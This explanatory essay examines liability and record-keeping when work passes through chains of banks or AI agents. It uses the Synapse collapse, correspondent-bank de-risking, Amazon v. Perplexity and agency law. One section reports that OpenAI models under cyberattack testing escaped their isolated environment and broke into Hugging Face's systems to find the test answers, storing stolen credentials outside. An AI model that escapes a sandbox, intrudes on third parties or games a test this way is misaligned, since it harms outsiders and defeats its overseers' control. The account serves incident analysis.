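Yotta, a savings app, and Copper, an app for teenagers, offered accounts but were not banks. Synapse linked such apps to banks that held the money, issued the cards and made the payments. This account comes from the *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025), which the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) filed against Synapse. The complaint contains one side's allegations, although the trustee who had taken over Synapse agreed to a judgment.

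The banks kept customers' money in pooled accounts. From 2023 many of these were in the name of a Synapse subsidiary, and Synapse had the job of tracking how much of each pool belonged to whom. Synapse had begun in 2017 with one of the banks, Evolve Bank & Trust. In 2023 it marketed a new program to the apps as a way to get their customers more deposit insurance, and divided the work:

- AMG National Trust Bank and several others held the savings.
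- Evolve still covered debit-card purchases and received wages and other incoming transfers.
- Lineage Bank sent outgoing transfers on Synapse's instructions.

One customer's money could therefore pass through three banks in a month, and each bank saw only its own part. By September 2023 Evolve and Synapse both knew that Evolve held tens of millions of dollars less than it should have, and they later blamed each other in public.

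### The freeze

Synapse had a buyer when it filed for bankruptcy on April 22, 2024. The buyer required Synapse and Evolve to settle their dispute and fill the gap first, but the two could not agree. On May 11 Synapse stopped sending Evolve its daily ledger reports, and Evolve lost access to the online dashboard that showed customers' balances. Evolve froze all activity that day, and Lineage did the same. Customers could not use their cards, withdraw savings or receive their pay, and some told the authorities they could not afford food or rent.

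The court appointed Jelena McWilliams as trustee. She had led the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits. In June she reported that customers had balances of $265 million but the banks held only $180 million for them, according to NBC Los Angeles. Later estimates of the shortfall ranged from $60 million to $96 million. The banks raised their count of the money they held for customers to $219 million, and by December they had returned more than $191 million, or 87%, according to the trustee's report on the website of the law firm Cravath (2024).

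McWilliams, the trustee, never established the exact size of the shortfall. In a motion quoted in Chapter11Cases' *Synapse Financial Trustee Seeks to End Chapter 11 Case*, she blamed a lack of money and some banks' refusal to hand over data. Evolve had to hire a consultant to work out what each customer should get, and Lineage hired a former Synapse employee. Some customers waited more than eight months.

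### How the banks' totals can hide a gap

An invented example shows how such a gap can arise. Ana, Ben and Cara each pay $100 into an app, and a middleman puts the $300 in a pooled account at Bank 1. The middleman later moves $200 to Bank 2 but still uses Bank 1 for card payments. Ana then spends $40 by card, and Bank 1 pays the shop from the pool. The middleman deducts the $40 from its total for Bank 1 but forgets to deduct it from Ana's balance.

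| | Bank's own records | Middleman's ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | $300 − $200 − $40 = $60 | $60 |
| Bank 2 | $200 | $200 |
| Both banks | $260 | $260 |
| Ana, Ben and Cara | No individual balances | $100 + $100 + $100 = $300 |

Each bank could compare its total with the middleman's every night and find nothing wrong. The $40 gap appears only when someone adds up the customers' balances and compares the sum with the combined money at the two banks.

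Gaps of the same size can have different causes. If the middleman forgot Ana's purchase, the three customers should have $260 between them, and nobody has lost anything. But if Ana bought nothing and Bank 1 sent $40 to a stranger by mistake, the totals would be the same, yet the customers should have $300 and someone will lose $40. An investigator needs the record of the individual payment to tell these cases apart.

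Synapse's records were worse than the middleman's, because its totals for the banks were wrong too. The evidence was also at risk, because the company that supplied Synapse's database planned to cut off the service on June 30, 2024 over unpaid bills, as PYMNTS's *Synapse Trustee Fights to Retain Crucial Data* reported.

### What customers got back

The CFPB sued Synapse in August 2025, mainly to find money for the customers. It sought a penalty of $1, because it can compensate victims from its pool of past fines only after winning a penalty. The court entered the judgment in September and dismissed the bankruptcy in November. A bankruptcy lawyer told Banking Dive that by then there was no money left even to pay the trustee.

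On November 28, 2025, the CFPB allocated $46,248,291 to Synapse's victims, according to its *Civil Penalty Fund* page. An allocation sets money aside for the agency to distribute later. The sum is below the lowest estimate of the shortfall. It is close to the $47.3 million that the CFPB (2026) reported as available in the fund on September 30, so it may reflect the money available as much as customers' losses.

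### The rule that regulators proposed

In September 2024 the FDIC proposed a rule on records for pooled accounts. A bank would have to reconcile these accounts daily, so that the balances reflected what each person owned, and arrange an independent check of its outside record-keepers every year, according to American Banker's *FDIC proposes new custodial deposit rule, finalizes merger policy*. Some accounts would be exempt, including those that brokers hold under securities law. The FDIC's board approved the proposal unanimously, but its vice chairman, Travis Hill, worried about the burden on banks. The law firm Davis Polk noted in *Banking agencies scrutinize bank-fintech partnerships* (2024) that the proposal made no allowance for a bank's size or the number of such accounts it held.

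The FDIC withdrew three other proposals in March 2025. It left this one in place without saying what it planned to do with it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Administration Outlook* (2025).

In the invented example, the rule would probably have exposed the error overnight, because Bank 1 would have needed a list of owners whose shares added up to $60. But if Bank 1 copied the list from the middleman, it could copy the middleman's mistakes too. The yearly independent check is meant to catch such mistakes.

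Evolve and Synapse had known about the gap at Evolve for more than six months before the bankruptcy and were still arguing over who should fill it, so daily reconciliation would not have settled the dispute. They also needed an agreed deadline for resolving a mismatch and a rule for what would happen to customers' money if they missed it.

### Two halves of the Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The test environment was meant to be isolated from the internet, but the models got out and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test, according to OpenAI (2026). Nobody had hired the agents, and there was no delegation chain between companies. The case is still useful for studying chains because Hugging Face was in the position of an outsider who is harmed by an agent and cannot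 identify its operator.

The intrusion reached Hugging Face's main systems between July 11 and 13. The two companies then pieced the story together in these steps:

- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had broken in. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it.
- **July 17:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.
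- **July 19:** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. Staff linked the activity to a test but had no sign of a connection with Hugging Face.
- **July 20:** OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account at an outside company, and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials after the break-in. Its own investigation had also turned up the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

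OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day. The dates from July 17 to 20 come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. In it, the company accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the timeline in hours instead of days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). But even with a complete record of its own side, it could not identify the other. The two companies connected their investigations because both held the same credentials and account name and were willing to compare them. Synapse's banks had no equivalent detail in common for each customer, and some would not share what they had.

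The match was also partly luck, because the agents happened to leave the credentials where OpenAI could find them. Companies that hire each other's agents could put a matching detail in their records on purpose.

### What a usable record holds

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what an investigator needs in order to judge an agent's conduct afterward. They list five questions, which apply to the furniture maker's case as follows:

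| Question | What the records would need |
|---|---|
| What happened? | Every message C sent, with the recipient, time and attachments |
| In what context? | Failed attempts, approvals and handovers, as well as the final action |
| Did it break a rule? | The limit on customer data, and the details needed to test it |
| Who was responsible? | The chain from C back to the furniture maker |
| Is the evidence trustworthy? | Protection against later changes |

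Even a long log can lack the information needed to answer one of these questions. Suppose C's log lists all twelve messages to carriers but not the attachments, and the furniture maker wants to know whether C obeyed the rule to send customer details only to the winning carrier. Nian and colleagues allow three answers to such a question: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or there is too little evidence in the record to tell. The third answer applies here because the attachments could have contained customer details, and logging more messages in the same format would not help.

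They also grade how well a record resists tampering. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the next, nobody can delete or reorder entries. Above that, each entry contains a code computed from the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the links after it. At the highest level, entries also carry digital signatures that outsiders can check. The protection must be there from the start. If B's company signs its log only after the furniture maker complains, the signature shows that nobody has changed the log since it was signed, but not that it was accurate before.

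### When B's log is missing

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how much of a chain an investigator can recover. The chain for each relevant action runs from whoever acted back to the principal, and only the unbroken part counts. Attribution completeness is the share of actions whose whole chain is recoverable. Attribution chain depth is the average number of parties recovered per action.

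The furniture maker's case has 15 relevant actions: A hires B, B hires C, C books the carrier, and C sends the order file to each of twelve carriers. The chain behind each of C's 13 actions runs from the furniture maker through A and B to C. Suppose each agent's log names the party that gave it the task and any agent it hired, but B's company has lost its log.

C's log shows that B hired it, so the investigator can go from C to B. A's log shows that A hired B. But B may have had fifty clients that day, and nothing proves that it hired C for this one. The unbroken part of the chain stops at B. If A and C had both recorded a reference number for the furniture maker's job, the investigator could connect the two ends without B's log:

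| Action | Number | Parties in full chain | Recovered without B's log | Recovered with a shared reference number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hires B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B hires C | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C books or sends the file | 13 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| **Attribution completeness** | | 100% | 1/15, or 7% | 100% |
| **Attribution chain depth** | | 57/15 = 3.8 | 29/15 ≈ 1.9 | 3.8 |

If C's log did not record who hired it, depth would fall from 1.9 to 1.0, but completeness would still be 7%. The furniture maker would know only that C had acted, not that it should question B's company, and completeness alone would not show that loss.

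C would get the number from B, and B could pass on the wrong one. A signed copy of the original instruction, or an identity token that names each agent, would be better evidence.

The two measures also cover only who took part, not what they told each other. To let the furniture maker find where its limit on customer data disappeared, both sides of every handover should log the full instruction, the permissions and a list of the data that changed hands. Then, even if B's log is missing, the furniture maker can compare A's copy of what it sent to B with C's copy of what it received. If A's copy contains the limit and C's does not, the limit was lost at B. Without B's log, the furniture maker still could not learn why B chose C or what other offers B had, and if C's log were missing too, it would have to ask the carriers. Such records might not prove in court that B caused the loss.

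Nian and colleagues also tested a way to recover authorship when the logs are missing. Each agent's model leaves a faint statistical pattern in its text that an investigator with the right keys can look for later. In groups of four to six agents, this method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. But with all names removed, they report agent-level attribution of only 22% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. If B's company had used the technique from the start, it might help show that B wrote the instruction C received, but it can't show who hired B.

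### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Logging itself seems to add little delay. Nian and colleagues cite a system that checks and records each action before an agent carries it out, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. For the furniture maker's 15 actions, that comes to about an eighth of a second, while a single response from an AI model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds. But the system mainly records which agent acted, not the whole chain above it, so the measured delay leaves out the part of the record that is hardest to get when several companies are involved. The researchers built the system themselves and have not yet carried out a complete audit of a working deployment.

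Storage and upkeep may cost more than the delay. Synapse's trustee nearly lost the database because nobody had paid the supplier. If B's company fails, someone has to keep paying to store its logs for as long as customers can bring claims. A marketplace could fund this with a small charge on each job, collected before any company is in trouble.

Privacy is a harder objection. A log that contains the order file is one more copy of sixty people's names, addresses and telephone numbers, and it might attract thieves more than the original does. Nian and colleagues suggest recording less, blacking out details, or encrypting them, but they have not established which methods would keep a record good enough for an audit. The log could instead store a hash, a short code computed from the file. If a carrier later produces the file it received, the furniture maker can recompute the hash and check whether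 it matches. The hashes would not match if C had deleted even one column before sending the file, so the log should also list the types of data the file contained.

Investigators need to protect the logs too. Hugging Face first tried to analyze its records with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and this also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. An investigator who planned to send the furniture maker's logs to an outside AI service would likewise have to decide whether to let the customers' details leave the company.

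The companies may also have commercial reasons to keep their logs private. A new random reference number for each job would hide the client's name from C, but B's log would still show A which booking agents B uses and what they charge. Nian and colleagues leave open how several companies could reach a joint finding without any of them seeing the complete record.

B's company could instead leave an encrypted copy of its log with an independent keeper, which would open the relevant entries only in a dispute. This would otherwise keep B's prices private, and it would preserve the evidence if B's company went bankrupt. B could still leave entries out, but A's and C's copies of the handovers could expose some omissions. The companies would have to agree to disclosure in the contract before the job begins, because B's company could refuse after a loss, as some of Synapse's banks did when the trustee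 could request their data but not compel them to provide it.

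## Banks that cut off whole countries, and websites that block all agents

A correspondent bank that can't tell which of its respondents will cause trouble can investigate them all more closely or drop them all. De-risking means ending relationships with whole countries or classes of customer to avoid risk instead of managing it. Banks do this because they can be held liable for other people's conduct. If a stranger's payment can lead to a large fine, a bank can protect itself by refusing everyone who resembles that stranger, including many honest people. Since 2025 Amazon has tried to keep other companies' AI agents out of its online store, which may be the start of a similar retreat from agents.

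### Fewer relationships, more payments

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, counted correspondent relationships from the messages banks sent over Swift. The number of relationships fell by about 25% between 2011 and 2020, according to the BIS's *Correspondent banking trends persisted in 2020, even as payment landscape changed* (2021). By 2022 the fall had reached about 30%, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* (2023). The annual series ended with the 2022 figures because the BIS had promised to publish it only until 2023.

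Over the same years, the number of payments through these relationships rose by 61% and their value by 37%. Since there were also fewer relationships, the average one carried about 2.3 times as many payments in 2022 as in 2011.

The number of active correspondent banks can fall for reasons other than de-risking. A bank counts as active if it sent or received at least one message in the year, so a merger of two banks can lower the total even if no customer loses service. But *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, a BIS study by Rice, von Peter and Boar, cites earlier reviews that found correspondents had become less willing to take on new respondents and were choosing which existing ones to drop.

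### Why a bank drops an honest respondent

An invented example shows how a bank might decide. A respondent pays its correspondent $40,000 a year in fees, and checking the respondent costs $25,000. Each year there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that criminals will use the account and the correspondent will have to pay a $500 million penalty, about a quarter of what HSBC paid in 2012.

| | Yearly amount |
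|---|---|
| Fees | $40,000 |
| Cost of checks | −$25,000 |
| Average cost of penalties ($500 million ÷ 10,000) | −$50,000 |
| Expected result | −$35,000 |

The correspondent closes the account even though the respondent is probably honest. The chance that the respondent would cause a penalty, even over ten years, is only about 1 in 1,000.

The account would be worth keeping if the yearly chance were below about 1 in 33,000, but banks can't measure such rare events that precisely. A compliance officer may believe a respondent is safe and still have no way to show whether the risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 50,000.

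Better checks may not make the account worth keeping. If spending another $10,000 on checks halved the risk, the average cost of penalties would fall to $25,000, but the correspondent would still expect to lose $20,000 a year. It could instead raise its fee above $75,000, but a small respondent might be unable to pay that.

A correspondent has much more reason to keep a large respondent. If the respondent pays $400,000 a year and costs the same to check, the correspondent expects to gain $325,000. Even at five times the risk, it would expect to gain $125,000 and would keep the respondent. A bank that reasons this way may drop a small, careful respondent and keep a large, careless one. Deutsche Bank's reluctance to lose its business with the Danske group fits this pattern.

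The correspondent also leaves the respondent's customers out of its calculation, because it has no financial reason to count their losses. If slower and more expensive payments cost those customers $100,000 a year, they lose nearly three times what the correspondent saves by closing the account.

### Barclays and Dahabshiil

People use the company Dahabshiil to send money abroad, especially to Somalia. It depended on Barclays for banking services in Britain, so Barclays handled money for Dahabshiil's customers much as a correspondent bank does for a respondent bank's customers. About 100,000 Somalis in Britain used Dahabshiil, according to the International Business Times' *Dahabshiil Wins Injunction Against Barclays Bank to Keep Money Flowing to Somalia*.

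After an internal review in late 2012 and early 2013, Barclays decided to reduce its dealings with money service businesses, particularly those that sent money to Somalia, as Mondaq's *Update on money service businesses* explains. In May 2013 it told Dahabshiil, one of these businesses, that it would end its services. Barclays later defended this as a "legitimate decision to exit these businesses" because of the sector's known risks of money laundering and terrorist financing, according to FinTech Futures' *Barclays loses High Court battle on remittance closures*. That reason applied to the whole sector rather than to Dahabshiil's own conduct.

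Dahabshiil sued Barclays under competition law, claiming that the bank was abusing a dominant market position. On November 5, 2013, Mr Justice Henderson ordered Barclays to keep serving the company until a trial or a further order, according to Brick Court Chambers' *International money remitter wins interim injunction against Barclays* (2013).

The judge had to compare the harm each side might suffer before a trial. Dahabshiil had found no comparable service at another bank, so money awarded later would not have made up for losing its account. Barclays was unlikely to lose money by continuing, and the companies that had sued promised to cover any loss. This account comes from Bristows' *High Court grants injunctions against Barclays in a non-FRAND competition case*.

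That reasoning works for ordinary losses, but Barclays's stated concern was financial crime. A remittance company's promise would cover little of a penalty like HSBC's, even if such a penalty was very unlikely before the trial.

The order was also temporary. Henderson found that the question of Barclays's dominance deserved a trial, but did not decide whether the bank had broken the law. Competition law offers little help to a customer whose bank is one of many, even if all of them refuse the customer for the same reason.

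### Tonga and Samoa

Tonga and Samoa rely on money from relatives working abroad, and the banks that receive it need foreign partner banks. Australian and New Zealand banks have been reducing or ending their services in parts of the Pacific, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Tide going out on Pacific banking services* (2021). From 2011 to 2019, the number of correspondent banking relationships in Melanesia and Polynesia fell at twice the worldwide rate. Islands Business (2023) reported that two small banks in Tonga had lost their US dollar accounts.

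The Reserve Bank of Australia compared relationships with the payments that passed through them. The changes from 2011 to 2022 were:

| Country | Relationships | Number of payments | Value of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonga | −49% | +28% | −33% |
| Samoa | −52% | +39% | +278% |
| Fiji | −66% | +43% | +61% |
| Vanuatu | −65% | +38% | +14% |

None of these countries lost all access. Samoa had about half as many relationships as before, yet the value of its payments nearly quadrupled. Tonga sent and received more payments, but their total value fell by a third. The figures do not show whether the lost relationships caused that fall.

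Both countries now depend more heavily on each remaining partner bank, so losing another would disrupt more payments. In Tonga, the average relationship handled about two and a half times as many payments in 2022 as in 2011.

The foreign banks also had some reason to be cautious about Samoa. According to Islands Business, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) attributed the pressure on Samoa's banks to low profits, weak supervision against money laundering and the reputation of the country's offshore sector. A correspondent familiar with the offshore banks in Antigua would have had reason to ask questions. But if the correspondent leaves the country altogether, a family receiving wages from New Zealand loses access too, even though it has nothing to do with the offshore sector.

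### Fines, low profits and weak controls

Researchers disagree about how much of the retreat comes from fear of penalties. In *Developments in Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* (2018), the Reserve Bank of Australia asked whether banks were overreacting to the rules and fines. In the IMF working paper *Challenges in Correspondent Banking in the Small States of the Pacific*, Alwazir, Jamaludin and colleagues (2017) put more weight on problems in the countries themselves. They found that weak controls against money laundering, combined with large flows of remittances, contributed to banks' decisions to leave. International banks have also been simplifying their operations, and FATF blamed confusion about the rules as well.

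These explanations are hard to separate because they all affect the same calculation. In the invented example, the correspondent would keep the account if fees were $40,000 higher, or if the chance of a penalty were a quarter as large. A bank could truthfully give either low profits or the risk of a fine as its reason for closing the account. Surveys of banks' reasons therefore can't show how many accounts banks would have kept if penalties alone had been lower.

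The reason a bank was cut off still matters, because it determines which remedy could work. Training a respondent bank's compliance staff helps if its controls are weak, but does little for a well-run bank that is too small to be a profitable customer.

### What exporters lost

The harm from the closures is also hard to measure. A correspondent might leave a country because trade there is already shrinking, and anyone making a simple comparison would then mistake the decline for an effect of the bank's departure.

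Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, in *Broken Relationships*, dealt with this problem by studying individual exporters in emerging Europe. According to their policy brief, *How the Withdrawal of Global Correspondent Banks Hurts Emerging Europe*, they used an unexpected change by a US regulator. The exporters had not caused the change, so it offered a way to separate the effect of losing a correspondent from the exporters' existing problems.

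When local banks lost correspondent services, their business customers' exports fell significantly, and small and medium-sized companies suffered most. Companies made up only part of the loss by selling more at home. Their total revenue and employment fell, and some closed. Countries more exposed to the loss of correspondent services also exported less of the affected products overall, so other exporters there evidently did not take over all the lost business.

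This is good evidence that the closures harmed people who had no say in them. It also suggests that regulatory pressure can drive correspondents away, but not that such pressure caused most of the worldwide decline. The study measures lost trade but not how much crime was prevented, so it can't show whether the closures did more harm than good.

### Whether the money moved out of sight

A small Tongan bank that loses its dollar account can become a nested bank, sending its payments through another bank's dollar account. The correspondent may then handle some of the same payments as before while knowing less about where they came from. Customers might also turn to cash couriers or informal dealers. Central Banking's *BIS research finds 20% drop in active correspondent banks* reported a warning from Rice, von Peter and Boar that correspondent banks' retreat could push people into "unregulated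 channels".

The available figures can't show how often either has happened, because payment chains "cannot currently be identified" in the data, according to BIS's *CPMI quantitative review of correspondent banking data*. The rise in payment messages is consistent with longer chains. If a payment that once went directly from one bank to another now passes through two more banks, it needs three messages instead of one. The ABA Banking Journal raised this possibility when it reported the figures for 2017. But ordinary growth in trade and remittances would also increase the number of messages.

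Longer chains are therefore plausible but unproven. Cash and informal transfers are even harder to count, because they may leave no Swift message. If de-risking pushes payments into these channels, each bank may reduce its own risk while making more money invisible to the authorities.

### Three remedies

In 2016 FATF clarified that correspondents need not check each of their respondents' customers, but this did not visibly slow the decline in relationships. The number of relationships fell by 4.1% in 2017 and by about 4% in both 2020 and 2022, though it might have fallen faster without the clarification. In the invented example, clearer guidance could reduce the cost of checks, but even free checks would leave the correspondent with an expected loss of $10,000. For the guidance to work, the bank would also have to believe that a penalty was less likely, and banks judge that by what supervisors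 do.

Shared databases have the same limit. If many correspondents shared one file on each respondent, the cost of checks might fall from $25,000 to $5,000, but the correspondent would still expect to lose $15,000 a year. A shared file could also reduce the risk if it recorded why other banks had left. For example, the bank that replaced JPMorgan as Danske's correspondent could have learned of JPMorgan's concerns. But an honest respondent could then lose all its accounts at once because of one wrong entry, so respondents would need a way to see and correct their files.

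The World Bank has tried a more direct approach in the Pacific, with a project that took effect in April 2025 and runs to 2030 (Pacific Islands Forum, *CBR Project 2025 Annual Report*, 2026). Eight countries, including Tonga and Samoa, each committed $9 million of their allotment from the World Bank's fund for poorer countries (World Bank, *Safeguarding Financial Lifelines in the Pacific*, 2025). The project offers temporary correspondent services to a country that loses access, along with technical help (World Bank, *Solomon Islands Joins Regional Initiative to Safeguard Financial Lifelines*, 2025).

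Temporary services could keep remittances and import payments moving while a country looks for a new partner, which is valuable where one closure could cut off a large share of payments. They do not by themselves make the country more attractive to a private bank. Technical help might, if better local controls reduce the risk, but the project is too new to tell.

Public money could also subsidize the accounts directly. Spread over six years, $9 million is $1.5 million a year, enough to cover the expected loss on about 40 accounts like the one in the example. But even the full $9 million is far less than a single $500 million penalty, and a bank that fears such a penalty may refuse the subsidy. None of the three remedies limits what a careful correspondent would have to pay if a respondent deceived it.

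### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The best-known dispute over blocking AI agents concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet includes an optional agent called the Assistant, which can shop for its user. No agent hires another in this case, but it tests whether a website can refuse an agent that a customer has chosen. A federal appeals court ruled on it in August 2026, and the opinion by Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, describes how the Assistant works:

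1. The user asks the Assistant to find an item on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for using the site, which the Assistant follows.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store, and it objected again afterward. Browsers normally send websites a short label, the user-agent string, that describes the visiting software. Perplexity chose not to use a label that would reveal the Assistant, because Amazon could then have blocked it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the label after Amazon first detected the Assistant.

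Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and California laws against computer intrusion. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems while the case continued, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Chesney saw strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. She relied on an earlier case that Facebook won against a company that kept using its site after Facebook told it to stop.

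The appeals court suspended the order and then, on August 4, canceled it. Smith reasoned that the law applies to a person who gains access to a computer, and that the Assistant is a tool. The user enters Amazon's site with the tool's help, while Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. Smith also warned that Amazon's interpretation of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

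The decision covers only these facts and these two laws. It leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other ways, and whether closer control of the Assistant would change the result. It also allows Amazon to restrict access through the terms its customers accept.

On September 10 the appeals court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon has moved away from its argument that the agent's visits amount to hacking.

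Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, the evening before. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was breaking Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use passwords and payment details without seeing them.

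### Competition or fear of liability

Blocking agents is a form of de-risking only if the website is trying to avoid liability for what the agents do. Amazon has raised security concerns, but the appeals court found its evidence limited. Only one of the risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon's.

The commercial reasons are easier to see. Agents can skip advertisements and sponsored search results, and Amazon complained that it had to change its systems so that advertisers would not pay for visits by software, according to RetailWire. Amazon also sells AI agents of its own, and Perplexity accuses it of trying to remove a competitor. Scot Wingo, who runs a company that helps retailers prepare for AI shoppers, told Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) that Amazon wants to be "the front door" instead of the back end of the internet. (Wingo's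 company benefits if more shopping moves to agents.)

Amazon's dealings with OpenAI also suggest that commercial terms matter. In 2025 Amazon updated its robots.txt file, which tells automated visitors which pages they may use, to exclude the software ChatGPT uses to fetch live information. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that such a file is not legally binding. In February 2026 the two companies announced a partnership that included a $50 billion investment by Amazon, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Amazon may still block the software, but the partnership shows that Amazon did not reject OpenAI as too dangerous to work with.

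One way to tell why a website blocks agents is to ask what would persuade it to let one in. A website that feared liability might accept an insured promise from the agent's company to pay for any harm. One that feared losing advertising revenue would want a share of the sales. In its public statement about Muse, Amazon asked for the broader right to decide whether to take part at all. Its conduct so far looks more like a fight over customers than a bank's exit from a risky country. The case is weak evidence about other websites, most of which, unlike Amazon, have no shopping agent to protect.

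### How blocking can reward agents that hide

Fear of liability could still lead websites to block agents. Suppose a small carrier earns $400 a year from bookings by agents and believes there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that an unwanted file like the furniture maker's will lead to a $5 million claim. The average cost is $500 a year, more than the bookings earn, so the carrier blocks every agent, including those that would have sent only a delivery address.

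The block works best against agents that identify themselves. If 90 of 100 agents do so and 10 pose as people, the carrier turns away the 90 and may let in the 10. This gives developers a reason to hide that their software is an agent, just as a bank that loses its account has a reason to send payments through someone else's. A website that counts only the agents that identify themselves also can't calculate what share of agent visits it recognizes, because it doesn't know the total.

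Finding the others costs money. Amazon's employees spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet, which a small carrier could not do. It could instead admit only agents that pass a "know your agent" check, but an unknown developer's agent might bring in too little business to cover the cost of the check. The carrier might then accept agents from two or three large companies and refuse the rest, much as a correspondent bank keeps its large respondents and drops the small ones.

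## Who is liable when a sub-agent does harm

The furniture maker overpaid about $3,400 for freight, and C sent the personal details of sixty customers to twelve carriers. Under existing law, the firm's best claim is probably against B's company and the customers' is probably against the firm, but both claims are uncertain. Anita Srinivasan points out that current rules are mostly written for a single AI system with a known developer and a known user, not for a chain of agents from several companies.

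Each claim has to be brought against a company, not a program. Suppose the furniture maker licenses A from a software developer and runs it itself, while B's and C's companies each run an agent they built. Suppose too that everyone is in California, except where European law applies.

### The common-law rule on subagents

In law, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act for a principal and under the principal's control, such as a broker who buys goods for a client. If the broker passes part of the job to a second broker, the second one may be a subagent. Section 3.15 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, reproduced in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), sets out the rule on subagents. The institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes restatements that summarize court-made law. They are not statutes, but courts often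 follow them.

Under section 3.15:

- An agent that appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct.
- The subagent is also an agent of the principal, and so owes the principal duties directly.
- An agent may appoint a subagent only if it has authority to do so. The authority is actual if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the appointment. It is apparent if an outsider reasonably believes in it because of something the principal did.

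### Applying the rule to companies

B and C are not agents in this legal sense. Agency requires two persons who both consent to it, and section 3.15 defines a subagent as a person. A program cannot consent, owe loyalty or pay damages. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* also concludes that current AI agents cannot form a true agency relationship, and notes that many scholars would apply product liability to their failures instead.

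The rule can still apply to the companies. B's company consents in advance when it lists B on a marketplace and lets B accept jobs. The furniture maker consents when it runs A and permits it to hire. The programs then carry messages between the companies, much as a web shop's software accepts orders for its owner. On this view, B's company is the furniture maker's agent, and C's company is the subagent.

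A court might reject this view for lack of control, since B's company may simply be selling a service on its own terms, as a moving company does. The court might also find that B's company had no authority to appoint anyone. If the marketplace's terms allow subcontracting, the furniture maker probably gave that authority by accepting them. If the terms don't mention subcontracting, the court would have to decide whether a request to "find freight" implied permission to hire a third company.

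B's company would gain little by arguing that it had no authority to hire a sub-agent. Under the Restatement, an agent must act only within its authority, so an unauthorized hire would itself breach that duty.

### Mobley v. Workday

An American court is already considering whether a software company can be its customers' agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's platform to screen applicants. He was rejected every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers. US laws against employment discrimination cover "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argued that Workday was one.

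In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims that Workday's software had put protected groups at a disadvantage. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) explains the distinction behind her ruling. A company that sells a spreadsheet is not an agent, even if an employer uses it to filter out everyone over forty, because the employer makes the decision. Workday's software allegedly recommended some applicants and rejected others, so the employers had handed part of the decision to Workday.

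Chang argues that an employer can have enough control over software whose rules it cannot inspect, because a principal needs only the right to control, even if it seldom uses that right. An employer can cancel the contract, switch off a feature or overrule a rejection. A clause calling the vendor an "independent contractor" does not settle whether the vendor is an agent, because courts look at how the relationship works.

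This reply helps the furniture maker against B's company, since the firm could cancel B's job or send B new instructions. It helps less against C's company, because the firm may have had no way to instruct C.

The case is still undecided. On June 22, 2026, Lin rejected most of Workday's latest attempt to have claims dismissed (Fellows, 2026, *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*). *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, notes in discussing the ruling that under California law, an employer's agent can be liable for its own discrimination even if the employer is not. Chang expects the case to reach summary judgment, a decision without a full trial, within the next few years.

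Even a win for Mobley would not settle the furniture maker's case, because the employment laws mention agents explicitly and Mobley's claim involves one step of delegation. California's employment regulations of October 2025 may reach further, because they cover anyone who acts for an employer "directly or indirectly", including through an automated system. If a screening company's software hired another company's scoring agent, that wording might cover both companies, but it would not cover freight.

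### The firm's claim for $3,400

The furniture maker first has to prove that it overpaid. It can do this without B's help, because the twelve carriers know what they quoted.

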